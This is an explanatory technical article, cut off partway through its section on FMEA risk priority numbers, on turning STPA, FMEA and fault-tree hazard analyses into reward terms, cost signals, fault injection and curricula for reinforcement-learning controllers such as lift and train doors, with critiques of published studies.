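# Turning hazard analyses (STPA, FMEA and fault trees) into reward terms for reinforcement learning

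## What do hazard analyses produce, and what can a learning agent use?

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before it runs. *Extension to Chapter 3.FMECA*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, traces one of the oldest methods to a US military procedure of November 1949. Engineers now apply such methods to aircraft, railways, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used it to train controllers for drones, emergency brakes and insulin dosing, all of which can injure people.

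Turning a hazard analysis into reward terms means expressing what analysts have written about a system as numbers an agent can learn from. Hazard analysis and reinforcement learning developed separately and have different vocabularies. A lift door is a simple example for introducing both.

### From loss to constraint

A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, such as death, injury or destroyed equipment. A *hazard* is a system state or condition that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. For the lift, the loss is an injured passenger. The two obvious hazards are that the door closes on a person in the doorway, or that it opens while the car is moving or away from a floor. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* list nearly the same pair for a train door.

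The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to that method, explains the difference between a hazard and a loss with the example of a nuclear power station. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on where people live, which the plant's engineers may not control. They do control the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. "Brake failure" is not a hazard, because it is a cause inside one component. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. The same reasoning applies to rewards. If designers penalise a state that the system must pass through, the agent learns to avoid doing its job.

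The analyst turns a hazard into a *safety constraint* by inverting the condition. For example, the door must not close while a person is in the doorway. A constraint can also specify the response if the hazard occurs. If the door does close on someone, the controller must detect this and reopen it.

### What each method delivers

*STPA* (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first name the losses and hazards, then draw a control structure, which is a diagram of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also keeps a *process model*, which is its estimate of the process's current state. The lift's door controller sends Open and Close commands to a motor, and its process model covers the door's position, the car's motion and whether something blocks the doorway.

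The analysts then go through the control actions one at a time, looking for *unsafe control actions* (UCAs), meaning control actions that lead to a hazard in a given context. Leveson and Thomas give four types and call the list provably complete. For the lift door they might look like this:

- The controller does not give an action that safety requires. The closing door meets a passenger and no Open command follows.
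- The controller gives an action that is unsafe in the context, such as Close while a person is in the doorway.
- The controller gives the action too early, too late or in the wrong order. Close arrives before the passengers have had time to walk through.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The motor keeps pushing after the door has touched someone.

Most of the information in an unsafe control action (UCA) is in its context. A command such as "close" is usually safe, since engineers would not include a command that was always unsafe. A complete UCA therefore names the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard that may follow.

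Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a UCA would occur or why a safe action would not take effect. For example, the light curtain, a row of beams across the doorway, might be dirty and wrongly report that the doorway is clear, or the controller might correctly send Open but the motor jams. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that analyzing a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios, far too many to balance sensibly as separate terms in one reward.

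*FMEA* (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis) starts with a system's components. Analysts list the ways each one can fail (its failure modes) and the effects of each failure. Tate's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2003) includes a sample worksheet for a car's front door, with columns for function, failure mode, effect, severity, cause, occurrence, current design controls, detection and risk priority number. The Indian standard *Failure Mode Effects Analysis* (2005) uses the name FMECA only when the analysis also assesses severity and probability of occurrence, though Lundteigen and Rausand note that people now use the two names almost interchangeably.

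A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. Analysts pick one unwanted *top event* and trace it back through logic gates to *basic events* such as component failures. An AND gate requires all of its inputs, while an OR gate requires only one. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, Teikari (2014) analyses a water supply with two pumps, either of which is enough alone. Each pump has four basic events, any of which can stop it (an OR gate), and the supply fails only if both pumps fail (an AND gate). Pairing each event from one pump with each event from the other gives 16 *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. If analysts have failure data for each basic event and assume the events are independent, they multiply the probabilities within a cut set to get its probability.

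Park, Park and Uematsu (2012), in *The Assessment to Achieve Safety of the Train Door System*, describe a light rail train with two guards against a door opening in motion: a lock, and a check that the door is closed and locked. In a simplified lift with the same two guards, both must fail before the door can open between floors, so the two failures together form a cut set.

*HAZOP* (Hazard and Operability Study) came out of the chemical industry. A team takes a section of the system and pairs guide words such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse" with parameters such as flow, pressure or time. Each credible pair is a deviation, and the team records its causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

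One row from each method, for the same lift, might read as follows.

| Method | What a row contains | Lift door |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Controller, type, control action, context, hazard | The door controller provides Close while a person is in the doorway; the door closes on a person |
| FMEA | Component, failure mode, effect, severity | Light curtain; output stuck at "clear"; the door closes on a person; high |
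| Fault tree | Top event, minimal cut set | The door opens while the car moves; lock fails and closed-and-locked check fails |
| HAZOP | Guide word and parameter, deviation, consequence | Less + time; the door stays open for less time than intended; it closes on a slow passenger |

These methods rest on different ideas of what an accident is. FMEA and fault trees look for failures, and HAZOP looks for deviations from intended operation. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the usual example, the Mars Polar Lander. The landing legs deployed as planned, which shook the footpad sensors. The sensors sent a momentary signal as required, and the computer registered this as touchdown and shut down the engines as specified. The craft hit the surface at about 80 km/h.

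A trained neural network can cause an accident in much the same way. If it closes the door on somebody, the hardware may be working and the network may be computing exactly the function it learned, so a list of component failures would not include the event. This makes UCAs the most natural starting point for a reward, though it doesn't settle which method is best overall. Leveson and Thomas, who are among STPA's developers, report that in comparisons it found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more. Teikari, reviewing all four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT, found the early experience with STPA very positive but wanted more independent evidence. Unlike STPA, the older methods also supply severity scores and failure probabilities, which are at least already numbers.

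### What the agent receives

At each time step the agent is in some *state*, for instance "door half closed, car stopped, doorway blocked". It chooses an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A run from start to finish is an *episode*. Grimstad and Morozov (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, distinguish the state from the *observation*, which is the part of the state that the agent receives. For example, a lift controller receives the light curtain's output but does not observe the passenger directly.

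Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, write as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $E$ is an average over everything random, such as when passengers arrive. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a penalty of 100 that arrives ten steps after the action that caused it counts as about 90. After 100 steps it counts as about 37, and after 500 steps as less than 1. If the lift controller acts ten times a second, 500 steps take only 50 seconds.

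A hazard analysis yields sentences about contexts and causes, but the agent gets one number per step, which a program has to compute from signals that the simulator or the sensors provide. For the UCA in the table, the Close command is easy to include because it is already a variable in the software. Detecting that a person is in the doorway is harder. A simulator may provide the person's position, but a real lift has only its light curtain, and if a hand slips between two beams, the program computes no penalty. The program also needs exact timings. In the handbook's example of an aircraft braking system, the brake command is too late if it comes more than "TBD seconds" after touchdown. Human readers can work with a figure that is still "to be determined", but somebody has to fill it in before a reward function can run.

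Causes are even harder for a learning agent to use. If a light curtain is dirty, for example, the agent didn't cause that and usually can't observe it, so there is nothing to reward or punish.

STPA is also a worst-case method, so analysts keep a UCA on the list even if it would usually do no harm, and even if a safeguard exists. A reinforcement learning agent instead maximises expected return, which is an average. Suppose that the agent earns one point for each second it saves, and that a hasty policy saves one second on every trip but closes the door on somebody once in 10,000 trips. If the penalty for that event is 5,000, the hasty policy comes out about 5,000 points ahead over 10,000 trips (ignoring discounting), and training will favour it. It loses if the penalty is 20,000. The designer can't tell from the UCA alone which penalty to use.

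### Where an analysis can enter training

The most direct option is a *penalty term*, a negative amount added to the reward when a stated condition holds. It is easy to write and works with any standard algorithm. Its drawback is that it combines safety and performance in the same sum, as in the lift arithmetic above.

Designers can instead record violations in a separate *cost signal*, leave the reward unchanged, and set a limit on the expected total cost. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of training, includes two kinds of cost. The agent incurs a binary cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a permitted region. Other costs grow with the violation, for example as the agent goes deeper into a hazard region or rises further above a height threshold. Neither kind requires a hazard analysis, and many published "safety costs" rest only on a benchmark designer's judgment that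 something, such as speeding, is bad.

An analysis can also change the *state features*, meaning what the agent observes. An agent cannot learn to adapt to a context it cannot detect, however large the penalty. The STPA process model lists the information the controller needs, and *STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) builds the states in its railway door study directly from that list. For the lift, the FMEA row about a stuck light curtain might lead designers to add a self-test signal as an input.

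A *termination rule* ends the episode when a hazard occurs. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from visual input, has a "hard" setting where any contact with lava ends the episode. The agent loses all the reward it could still have earned, which can be a strong deterrent, but it also stops gathering experience. On a task with damaging falls, two of the tested algorithms collected only a small reward for their initial leap before the episode ended. An agent can also gain by ending the episode. If the lift agent loses a point for each second that passengers wait, and closing the door on someone ends the episode, then injuring a passenger stops the losses. Designers therefore normally need to add a penalty at termination.

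The remaining route is to use the causes to choose the *training conditions*, without necessarily changing the reward function. A simulator can dirty the light curtain in some share of episodes, delay the motor, or begin an episode with the lock already broken. For a drone that lands badly in wind, Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest varying the wind more during training, perhaps through a *curriculum* (a planned order of conditions) in which the wind gradually strengthens.

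### Training with an analysis, or analysing with an agent

RL-STPA and STPA-RL are different, and Senczyszyn and colleagues warn readers not to confuse them. In RL-STPA, engineers analyse a trained policy and feed the hazards they find back into its training through the reward and the curriculum.

STPA-RL uses an agent to make the hazard analysis more complete. Engineers carry out the early steps of STPA by hand, build a simulation of a platform screen door from the results, and train an agent in it. They then record the paths on which the agent reaches a hazard and use them as candidate loss scenarios. The agent is not deployed on a real platform, but training it requires the same translation of unsafe control actions (UCAs) into rewards, so the study is useful evidence about how to write those rewards. Grimstad and Morozov also propose using agents to help analysts, by estimating failure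 probabilities in a fault tree or reducing the tree to its minimal cut sets, but theirs is a concept paper without experiments.

Much other work applies STPA to learning systems without retraining anything. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), for instance, three analysts spent about half a year examining a proposed use of reinforcement learning for insulin dosing, to see how well STPA works on such systems. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that combine STPA with learning systems and tabulated what each analysis produced. All 31 produced safety requirements, four added test cases and another four added new system architectures. The table lists no reward terms. DeepSTPA, their own extension of STPA, covers the reward function as something the developer can get wrong. It counts the developer as a controller, and for a learned emergency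 brake it lists "Incomplete reward function design" as one of the developer's unsafe control actions.

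## How is an unsafe control action written as a reward term?

An example of an unsafe control action (UCA) is "the train door controller gives the Open command while the train is moving." To use this sentence in a reward function, which must return a number at every time step, the designer splits it into parts and replaces the words that describe the context ("while the train is moving") with quantities a program can measure. The designer combines the parts into a true-or-false condition, called a *predicate*, and decides how much to subtract from the reward when the predicate is true.

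### Splitting the sentence

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gave UCAs a formal structure, with the aim of generating software requirements. A UCA has four parts:

$$(SC,\; T,\; CA,\; Co)$$

$SC$ is the source controller (here the door controller), $T$ is the type, $CA$ is the control action (Open) and $Co$ is the context (the train is moving). The type is either Provided or Not Provided. The context is a set of conditions, each giving one variable a value, such as "train motion = moving", and no variable may appear twice.

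Most parts of an unsafe control action carry over directly to reinforcement learning. The controller becomes the agent, the control action becomes one of the agent's actions, and the context becomes a condition on the state. "Provided" means that the agent chose the action at this step, and "Not Provided" means that it chose a different one. A program can check either case equally easily.

The structure also lets software list every combination of command and context, so engineers only need to strike out the harmless ones. Thomas records the verdicts in a *context table*. Opening a train's doors is harmless when it has stopped at a platform, hazardous when it has stopped elsewhere unless there is an emergency, and always hazardous when it is moving. A separate table covers the cases where the controller does not give the Open command. Its four variables have two values each, which makes 16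 contexts, but Thomas merges them into six rows. One row covers all eight contexts in which the train is moving, because keeping the doors shut is then right whatever the other variables are.

A context table with a number in each row would already be a crude reward function. Before adding the numbers, though, it's worth checking the table for contradictions. Suppose there is a fire on a moving train. If the doors open, passengers may fall out, and if they stay shut, passengers can't escape. Thomas writes $HP$ for "giving this command in this context causes this hazard" and $HNP$ for "not giving it causes this hazard", and requires for every pair of hazards that

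$$HP(H_1, SC, CA, Co) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg HNP(H_2, SC, CA, Co)$$

A controller sometimes has no safe choice, as when a car of a moving train is on fire and passengers are in danger whether they stay in it or get out. Thomas's usual remedy is to change the design, for example by letting passengers walk through to the next car and having the train brake. Reinforcement learning does not reveal the conflict. If the designer penalises both choices, training runs normally and the agent settles on the one with the smaller penalty. The ratio between the two penalties then determines whether passengers stay in a burning car, perhaps without anyone noticing that there was a decision to make.

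### From context words to a predicate

The program needs a signal that represents "moving". Thomas breaks each context variable down into the sensor readings that a real door controller would use to infer it.

| Context variable | Signals in Thomas's train example |
|---|---|
| Train motion | Three speed sensors |
| Doorway obstructed | Light curtain, door force sensor |
| Aligned with platform | Left and right platform sensors |
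| Emergency | Fire, smoke and toxic gas sensors |

Someone also has to decide how to combine the signals. In the detailed table that Thomas generates from these readings, the train counts as moving if one speed sensor reads "moving", even when the other two read "stopped". This rule is cautious for judging whether opening the doors is dangerous, but much less so for judging whether keeping them shut is. In one row, the toxic gas sensor has gone off, two speed sensors read "stopped" and one reads "moving", and the table classes keeping the doors shut as non-hazardous. If the third speed sensor is broken, a reward built from that row would not penalise the agent for leaving passengers in the gas.

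Continuous variables need cut-off points. For the door controller, Thomas reduces speed to two values, zero and not zero, because no other difference in speed matters for this hazard. The values must cover every possibility. "Open" and "closed" are not enough to describe a door, for example, because it can also be half open.

With speed $v$ as the signal, the predicate for the original UCA is

$$U(s,a) = [a = \text{Open}] \wedge [v > v_0]$$

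where $v_0$ is a small threshold, perhaps 0.1 m/s, below which the designer treats the train as standing still. Without it, sensor noise would trigger penalties at the platform. The hazard analysis doesn't supply this figure.

### A fixed penalty or one that grows

The simplest reward term subtracts a fixed amount $w$ whenever the predicate is true:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - w \cdot U(s,a)$$

With a fixed penalty $w$, opening the doors at 0.2 m/s loses the agent as much reward as opening them at 20 m/s. The penalty can instead scale with the margin of violation, for instance $k \cdot v$, where $v$ is the train's speed, which makes it 100 times as large in the faster case. A scaled penalty gives an agent early in training more to learn from, because less dangerous mistakes score better. But it also makes the penalty for small violations very small, so the agent may keep committing them if they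 earn enough task reward. It also assumes that harm rises in proportion to speed, which STPA does not establish. Some contexts, such as whether the train is at a platform, have no natural margin.

Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, derived growing penalties automatically from a mathematical model with a formal safety proof, rather than from a hazard analysis. The model describes a train protection system, and they adapted it to a simulated car that has to obey speed limits. A tool called ModelPlex turns the model into a formula that checks whether the model allows the agent's chosen acceleration in the current state.

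Replacing each comparison by its margin turns this yes-or-no check into a number. For example, "speed is at most the limit" becomes the limit minus the speed. "And" becomes the minimum of two margins, and "or" becomes the maximum. The result is positive when the decision is inside the safe envelope and negative when it is outside.

The formula looks ahead. It compares the distance to the next speed limit with the distance the vehicle needs to slow down:

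$$S = \frac{v^2 - d^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + v\varepsilon\right)$$

Here $v$ is the current speed, $d$ is the next speed limit, $A$ and $B$ are the maximum acceleration and braking, and $\varepsilon$ is the time between decisions. In their simulator, $A$ and $B$ are both 3 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 s. A car approaching a 40 km/h zone at 80 km/h therefore has to start braking about 66 metres before the sign. If it doesn't, it is penalised immediately, even though it is still within the current limit. A predicate that only checks for speeding would not trigger until the car passed the sign, when it would be too late to avoid the violation.

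The size of the penalty is harder to interpret. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the sign and the agent chooses to coast. Measured in distance, the car is 16 metres too late. But the formula also allows a late car to brake at full strength, and coasting falls short of that by 3 m/s². The "or" takes the maximum of −16 and −3, so the penalty is 3, even though the first number is in metres and the second is in metres per second squared. Qian and Mitsch recognise the problem with units and add scaling functions that let a designer give some parts of the formula more weight. One of them cubes every violation to penalise it more heavily. That turns −3 into −27, but it also turns −0.5 into −0.125, which reduces the penalty for small violations. For the speed limit, they use a version that instead takes the cube root of violations smaller than 1.

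The reward term excludes the margin whenever the agent is inside the envelope. Otherwise the agent could earn more by staying far from every boundary, and it would drive very slowly. When the agent violates the formula, the main version of the term subtracts the margin plus 1, so that even a tiny violation outweighs the other terms in the reward.

With this reward, some agents stayed under every limit, while others broke the limit where a slower zone followed a faster one. Qian and Mitsch also tested a deliberately unusual setting that encouraged agents to meet each limit only by the end of its zone. In that setting, two versions of the reward produced no violations of the formula, but the version with extra scaling on speed produced an agent that accelerated towards 80 km/h and entered the 40 km/h zone too fast. They conclude that the generated rewards generally matched the safety of a hand-tuned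 one. One generated reward also converged in 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for the hand-tuned one, but the two runs used different learning rates, so these figures aren't directly comparable. The safety proof covers the model, and an agent trained with penalties based on the model can still do something the model forbids.

### The platform screen door

*STPA-RL* is a better test of the procedure, because Chang, Kwon and Kwon started from an actual STPA. Their system is a platform screen door, the barrier between a station platform and the track. The analysis has four hazards, each with a safety constraint:

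- H01: the door opens while the train is running. It must stay closed while the train moves.
- H02: the door closes on a person or object. It must not close if the sensor detects an obstacle.
- H03: the door does not open after the train stops. It must open then.
- H04: the door does not close as the train prepares to depart. It must be closed when the train is ready.

The analysts included H03 because they counted passengers being unable to board as a loss. Without H03 in the reward, an agent could avoid all the other hazards by never opening the door.

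The state has three variables: the door (fully closed, opening, fully opened or closing), the train (stopped, ready to depart or moving) and an obstacle (present or absent). That makes 24 states and, with two actions, Open and Close, 48 state-action pairs. Each command moves the door one stage, and obstacles appear and disappear at random.

The published rule gives a reward of 1 for a safe action. The Open action counts as safe if an obstacle is present or the train is stopped, and the Close action counts as safe if there is no obstacle and the train is ready or moving. The method section also describes a negative reward for unsafe actions, but the case study gives no figure for it.

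The rule favours only Open in 16 states and only Close in the other eight. The remaining 24 state-action pairs are the hazards, which matches the paper's statement that half of all pairs are hazardous. These hazards divide as follows.

| Hazard | Action | Context | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H01 | Open | Moving, no obstacle | 4 |
| H02 | Close | Obstacle present, train in any condition | 12 |
| H03 | Close | Stopped, no obstacle | 4 |
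| H04 | Open | Ready, no obstacle | 4 |

In the first row, H01 is supposed to cover any opening while the train is moving, but it applies only when there is no obstacle. If the train is moving and the sensor detects an obstacle, the rule rewards Open. This affects four of the 48 pairs, one for each door position, and in all four the reward contradicts the constraint that the door must stay closed while the train moves. In the same four states, Close counts as a hazard.

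The published loss scenarios also show that the simulation treated opening a platform door beside a moving train as correct behaviour, so this was not just a slip in the write-up. Chang and colleagues define a loss scenario by the last safe step before a hazard. In scenario LS04, the train is moving, the door is fully closed and the sensor detects an obstacle. The agent opens the door, which counts as the safe step. The hazard comes one step later, when the obstacle has gone and the agent keeps opening the door. LS05 follows the same pattern with a door that is already opening.

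Another four rewarded pairs contradict the wording of H04's constraint, because the rule rewards Open when the train is ready to depart and an obstacle is present. This choice is easier to defend, because the train is still standing and most people would want the door to reopen for a trapped passenger.

Thomas's consistency check would have caught the four serious pairs. The agent has only two actions, so it has no safe option when opening beside a moving train leads to H01 and closing on an obstacle leads to H02. The simulation resolved this conflict through the order of its hazard checks, which starts with H02 for Close. In Thomas's train example, withholding Open is never hazardous while the train moves, and the controller has extra commands to stop a door partway, which this agent lacks. Part of the conflict is also artificial, because a Close command to a fully closed door can't trap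 anybody. The predicate for H02 should have included the door's position.

A repaired rule would reward Open if the train is stopped, or if it is ready and an obstacle is present, and reward Close otherwise. This swaps the preferred action in the four bad states. It doesn't resolve the case where someone is standing in a half-open door as the train moves off, which needs to be handled more by the train's brakes than by the door.

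Chang and colleagues trained the agent with A2C (advantage actor-critic), in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good each state is. Training ran for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.99. The average reward reached about 200, whereas an agent that chose the rewarded action at every step would collect 1,000. This is a poor score for a controller, especially on such a small problem. Because each state has one rewarded action, the best policy is the reward rule itself, which can be found without a neural network.

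But the study's aim was to find loss scenarios, not to deploy a controller, and a perfect agent would never reach a hazard. The trained agent still chose actions partly at random, and over 1,000 test episodes it produced 38 loss scenarios. H04 was the most frequent hazard, with 38% of the total, although it accounts for only four of the 24 hazardous pairs, or 17%. A likely reason is that H04 sits at a changeover. While the train stands at the platform the right command is Open, and once it is ready to leave the right command becomes Close. In the state with the door fully open, the train ready and no obstacle, the paper reports the hazardous Open action at a frequency of 52%. (The text files this case under H01, but by the paper's own definitions it belongs to H04.)

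These percentages describe where one half-trained agent went wrong in one simulator, not how often real platform doors fail. Chang and colleagues did not feed the loss scenarios back into training, so their study shows how to derive a reward from STPA but provides no evidence that doing so makes an agent safer.

### Too late and stopped too soon

The platform door analysis also listed unsafe control actions (UCAs) related to timing, but the 24 states don't include time. So if the train has stopped and the doorway is clear, Close counts as a hazard from the first step, and a door that opens one step late is treated the same as one that has just failed to open.

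A reward computed from the current state and action cannot detect a late command if the state doesn't record how long ago the train stopped. Suppose a train has stopped with a fire on board and its doors shut, and the agent commands Open. In one run the train stopped a second ago, and in another it stopped 40 seconds ago. The state and action are the same in both runs, so the reward is too. But only the second run contains the unsafe control action in Thomas's table, "Door open command is provided more than X seconds after train stops" in an emergency.

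A designer can approximate this UCA without memory by applying a small penalty at every step that the doors stay shut during an emergency, so that the total grows with the delay. This is often good enough, but it differs from what the analysts wrote. It penalizes the first second as well as the fortieth, and it pushes the agent to open the doors as early as it can, even though opening too early is also on the list of UCAs.

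To express the actual deadline, the program needs a timer:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tau_t + \Delta t & \text{if the train is stopped in an emergency with its doors shut} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The predicate is then $\tau > X$. Besides setting $X$, the designer has to choose whether to apply the penalty once, when the deadline passes, or at every step after it. If the penalty applies only once, an agent that has missed the deadline has no further penalty to avoid, and so no reason to open the doors.

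The agent should also observe the timer. If the timer exists only inside the reward function, the agent receives a penalty in some states but not in others that look the same to it, so it can learn only the average penalty across those states.

Errors of duration are sometimes easier to write as reward terms. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brake that stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. A reward term can detect this if the previous action is recorded, by checking that the brake was on at the last step, is off now, and the speed is still too high. (The rule against sudden changes in drug dose, discussed later for sepsis treatment, also needs the previous action.) For the train doors, Thomas avoids this need by making "stop closing" a separate command. "Stopped closing too soon" then becomes "gave the stop command while the door was not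 fully closed", and the current state is enough to check it. "Applied too long" usually still needs a timer, unless the analyst can say what state should have ended the action.

For rules about order, designers can use a *reward machine*, a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and moves between its own states as predicates become true. The reward depends on the machine's state as well as the environment's. For the fire example, the machine might have the states "normal", "waiting" and "overdue". A machine could also record whether the doors have fully opened since the train stopped, to check that they don't close before passengers have had a chance to get off. The machine has no clock, so at ten steps a second, a five-second deadline requires about 50 waiting states or a timer.

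A *temporal specification* is more compact. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for monitoring physical systems, adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false conditions. The emergency rule becomes

$$\Box\big((\text{stopped} \wedge \text{emergency}) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,X]}\, \text{doors open}\big)$$

The box means "at all times" and the diamond means "at some point in the next $X$ seconds". An "until" operator expresses how long an action must last, as in "brake until the speed is at or below taxi speed".

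Like the formulas of Qian and Mitsch, a temporal specification yields a margin, called *robustness*. For "at some point", robustness is the best margin in the time window, and for "at all times" it is the worst. Suppose the doors count as open at 90% of full width, and they reach at most 60% by the deadline. The robustness is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. It measures how far the doors fell short, not how late they were. Doors that reach 89% at the deadline and open fully a moment later score −0.01, and so do doors that jam permanently at 89%.

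### Temporal behavior trees

In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) tested a way to derive both the reward and the training order from a single specification. They argue that the usual method of converting a specification into an automaton, such as a reward machine, discards useful information, including the margins and the boundaries between subtasks.

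A temporal behavior tree has formulas in signal temporal logic at its leaves, such as "reach A" or "never come within 0.5 of a hazard". The branches combine them: do one and then the other, satisfy several at once, satisfy any one of several, or repeat. The whole tree has a robustness score, $\Phi_t$, which the program recalculates at each step from everything that has happened in the episode so far. The core of the reward is the change in that score:

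$$r_t^{\Delta} = \alpha\,(\gamma_s \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\gamma_s$ is a discount. This is potential-based shaping, which the next section explains.

On its own, this reward fails badly for safety rules. Once the agent has entered a hazard zone, a rule that it must never do so stays violated for the rest of the episode. The score depends on the worst moment so far, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the zone. A penalty that is applied only once has the same problem. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a term that, like an ordinary growing penalty, subtracts at every step an amount proportional to how far the agent is past the limit at that moment. A further term gives credit for progress on each of several simultaneous goals, since the tree's own score reflects only the least satisfied one.

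The curriculum also comes from the tree. The agent first trains on each leaf separately, moving on when its average robustness or its success rate over the last 80 episodes passes a threshold. It then trains on the combinations, and finally on the whole tree. If progress stalls at that point, the program can return the agent to its weakest subtask.

They compared the method with five alternatives on six tasks in two small simulated worlds, one a grid and the other a continuous plane in which the agent controls a moving point. They trained each method for 2 million steps with 20 random seeds. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the new method and three of the alternatives satisfied the full specification.

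| Task | Tree reward and curriculum | Robustness reward, no curriculum | Automaton-based reward | Reward only on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: reach a target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: red, then blue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Grid: repeat red, then blue | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Grid: reach while avoiding obstacles | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Plane: reach a target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
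| Plane: reach while avoiding hazards | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The robustness reward was enough for order and repetition, and the curriculum added nothing. The curriculum mattered when the agent had to reach a goal and stay safe at the same time. According to Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, an agent facing both demands from the start gets stuck between them, but one that has already learned to reach the target can learn to go around the hazard.

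Removing one part of the method at a time showed that the effect of the per-step safety penalty depended on the environment. On the plane, the full method scored 0.64, compared with 0.37 without the curriculum and 0.00 without the safety penalty. On the grid, removing the safety penalty changed nothing because a collision ends the episode before the agent can break the safety formula, so the penalty never applied. A designer who adds a penalty to a simulator with a termination rule should check that the penalty can be triggered.

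Even for the best score on the plane, results varied widely between training runs. Of the 20 runs, eight produced agents that satisfied the specification in at least 90% of episodes, two produced agents that never satisfied it, and the rest fell in between. The score also depended on settings that no specification supplies, such as the weight on the safety penalty. Lowering that weight from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the score from 0.64 to 0.20.

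The theory behind the reward also has gaps. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that a high expected return guarantees a minimum probability of satisfying the specification. But in a random environment, the policy with the highest return may not be the safest. A policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin and occasionally breaks the rule can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly. Their proof also assumes that the learning algorithm uses the same discount rate as the shaping term, which isn't true of the version that works. When they set the two rates equal, the score on the hazard-avoidance task in the plane fell to zero.

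None of the six specifications came from a hazard analysis, and none of the formulas has a time limit, although the language allows one. The experiments therefore support using temporal behavior trees for UCAs about order, but they don't test UCAs about acting too late. The grid agent also observes only its own position, not which targets it has already visited. It could manage without that record on a grid of 25 cells, but a door controller with a deadline would need to observe the clock.

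## What can be done with failure modes and fault trees?

A penalty can teach the agent to replace an unsafe control action with a different one, but the agent's actions usually don't cause failure modes. For example, no sequence of Open and Close commands makes the lift's light curtain more or less likely to stick at "clear".

A designer could still subtract an amount $w$ whenever the light curtain fails. If it fails with probability $p$ at each step, whatever the agent does, the expected discounted penalty is

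$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p\,w = \frac{p\,w}{1-\gamma}$$

If the agent cannot influence a failure, penalising it lowers every policy's expected score by the same amount. The best policy is still the best, and the penalty only adds noise to training. Penalising a failure directly makes sense only if the agent can influence it, for example because a door controller wears out its motor by reversing too often, or because the agent's job is to schedule repairs. For other failures, the designer has to use the FMEA in a different way.

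### Injecting the failure and charging for its effect

Each row of an FMEA contains a failure and its effect, and these belong in different parts of the training set-up. The failure goes into the simulator, which breaks the component in some episodes. The effect ("the door closes on a person") goes into the reward as a predicate, just as an unsafe control action does. The agent then loses reward for how it behaves when a component such as the light curtain is broken, and it can change that behavior. For example, it could close the door more slowly, or reopen it as soon as the door force sensor registers resistance.

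| FMEA column | Place in training | Light curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Fault that the simulator injects | Output stuck at "clear" |
| Effect | Predicate in the reward or cost signal | Door closes on a person |
| Severity | Size of the penalty | High |
| Occurrence | How often the simulator injects the fault | Say, 1 trip in 10,000 |
| Current controls | Signals the agent observes, if the control works during operation | Self-test signal |

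The same technique works for disturbances from outside the system, such as the wind in the drone study discussed later.

If the designer injects a fault at its real rate of 1 trip in 10,000, a training run of 100,000 trips contains about ten faulty ones, which is probably too few to learn from. Raising the rate to 1 in 10 does little harm if the agent has a self-test signal, because it can learn one behaviour for a working light curtain and another for a broken one. Without the signal, it has to use the same behaviour for both, so it will close the door slowly on every trip to guard against a fault that is 1,000 times as common in training as in reality.

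The designer can correct for this by multiplying the return from faulty trips by 0.001 and the return from normal trips by about 1.11, which restores the real averages. But the correction also shrinks the influence of each faulty trip, and the designer added more faulty trips to increase their influence. Some designers may prefer to leave the rate of faulty trips too high and accept a slower door.

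### The risk priority number

The penalty still needs a size, and many FMEAs seem to offer one. The *risk priority number* (RPN) is the product of three scores:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

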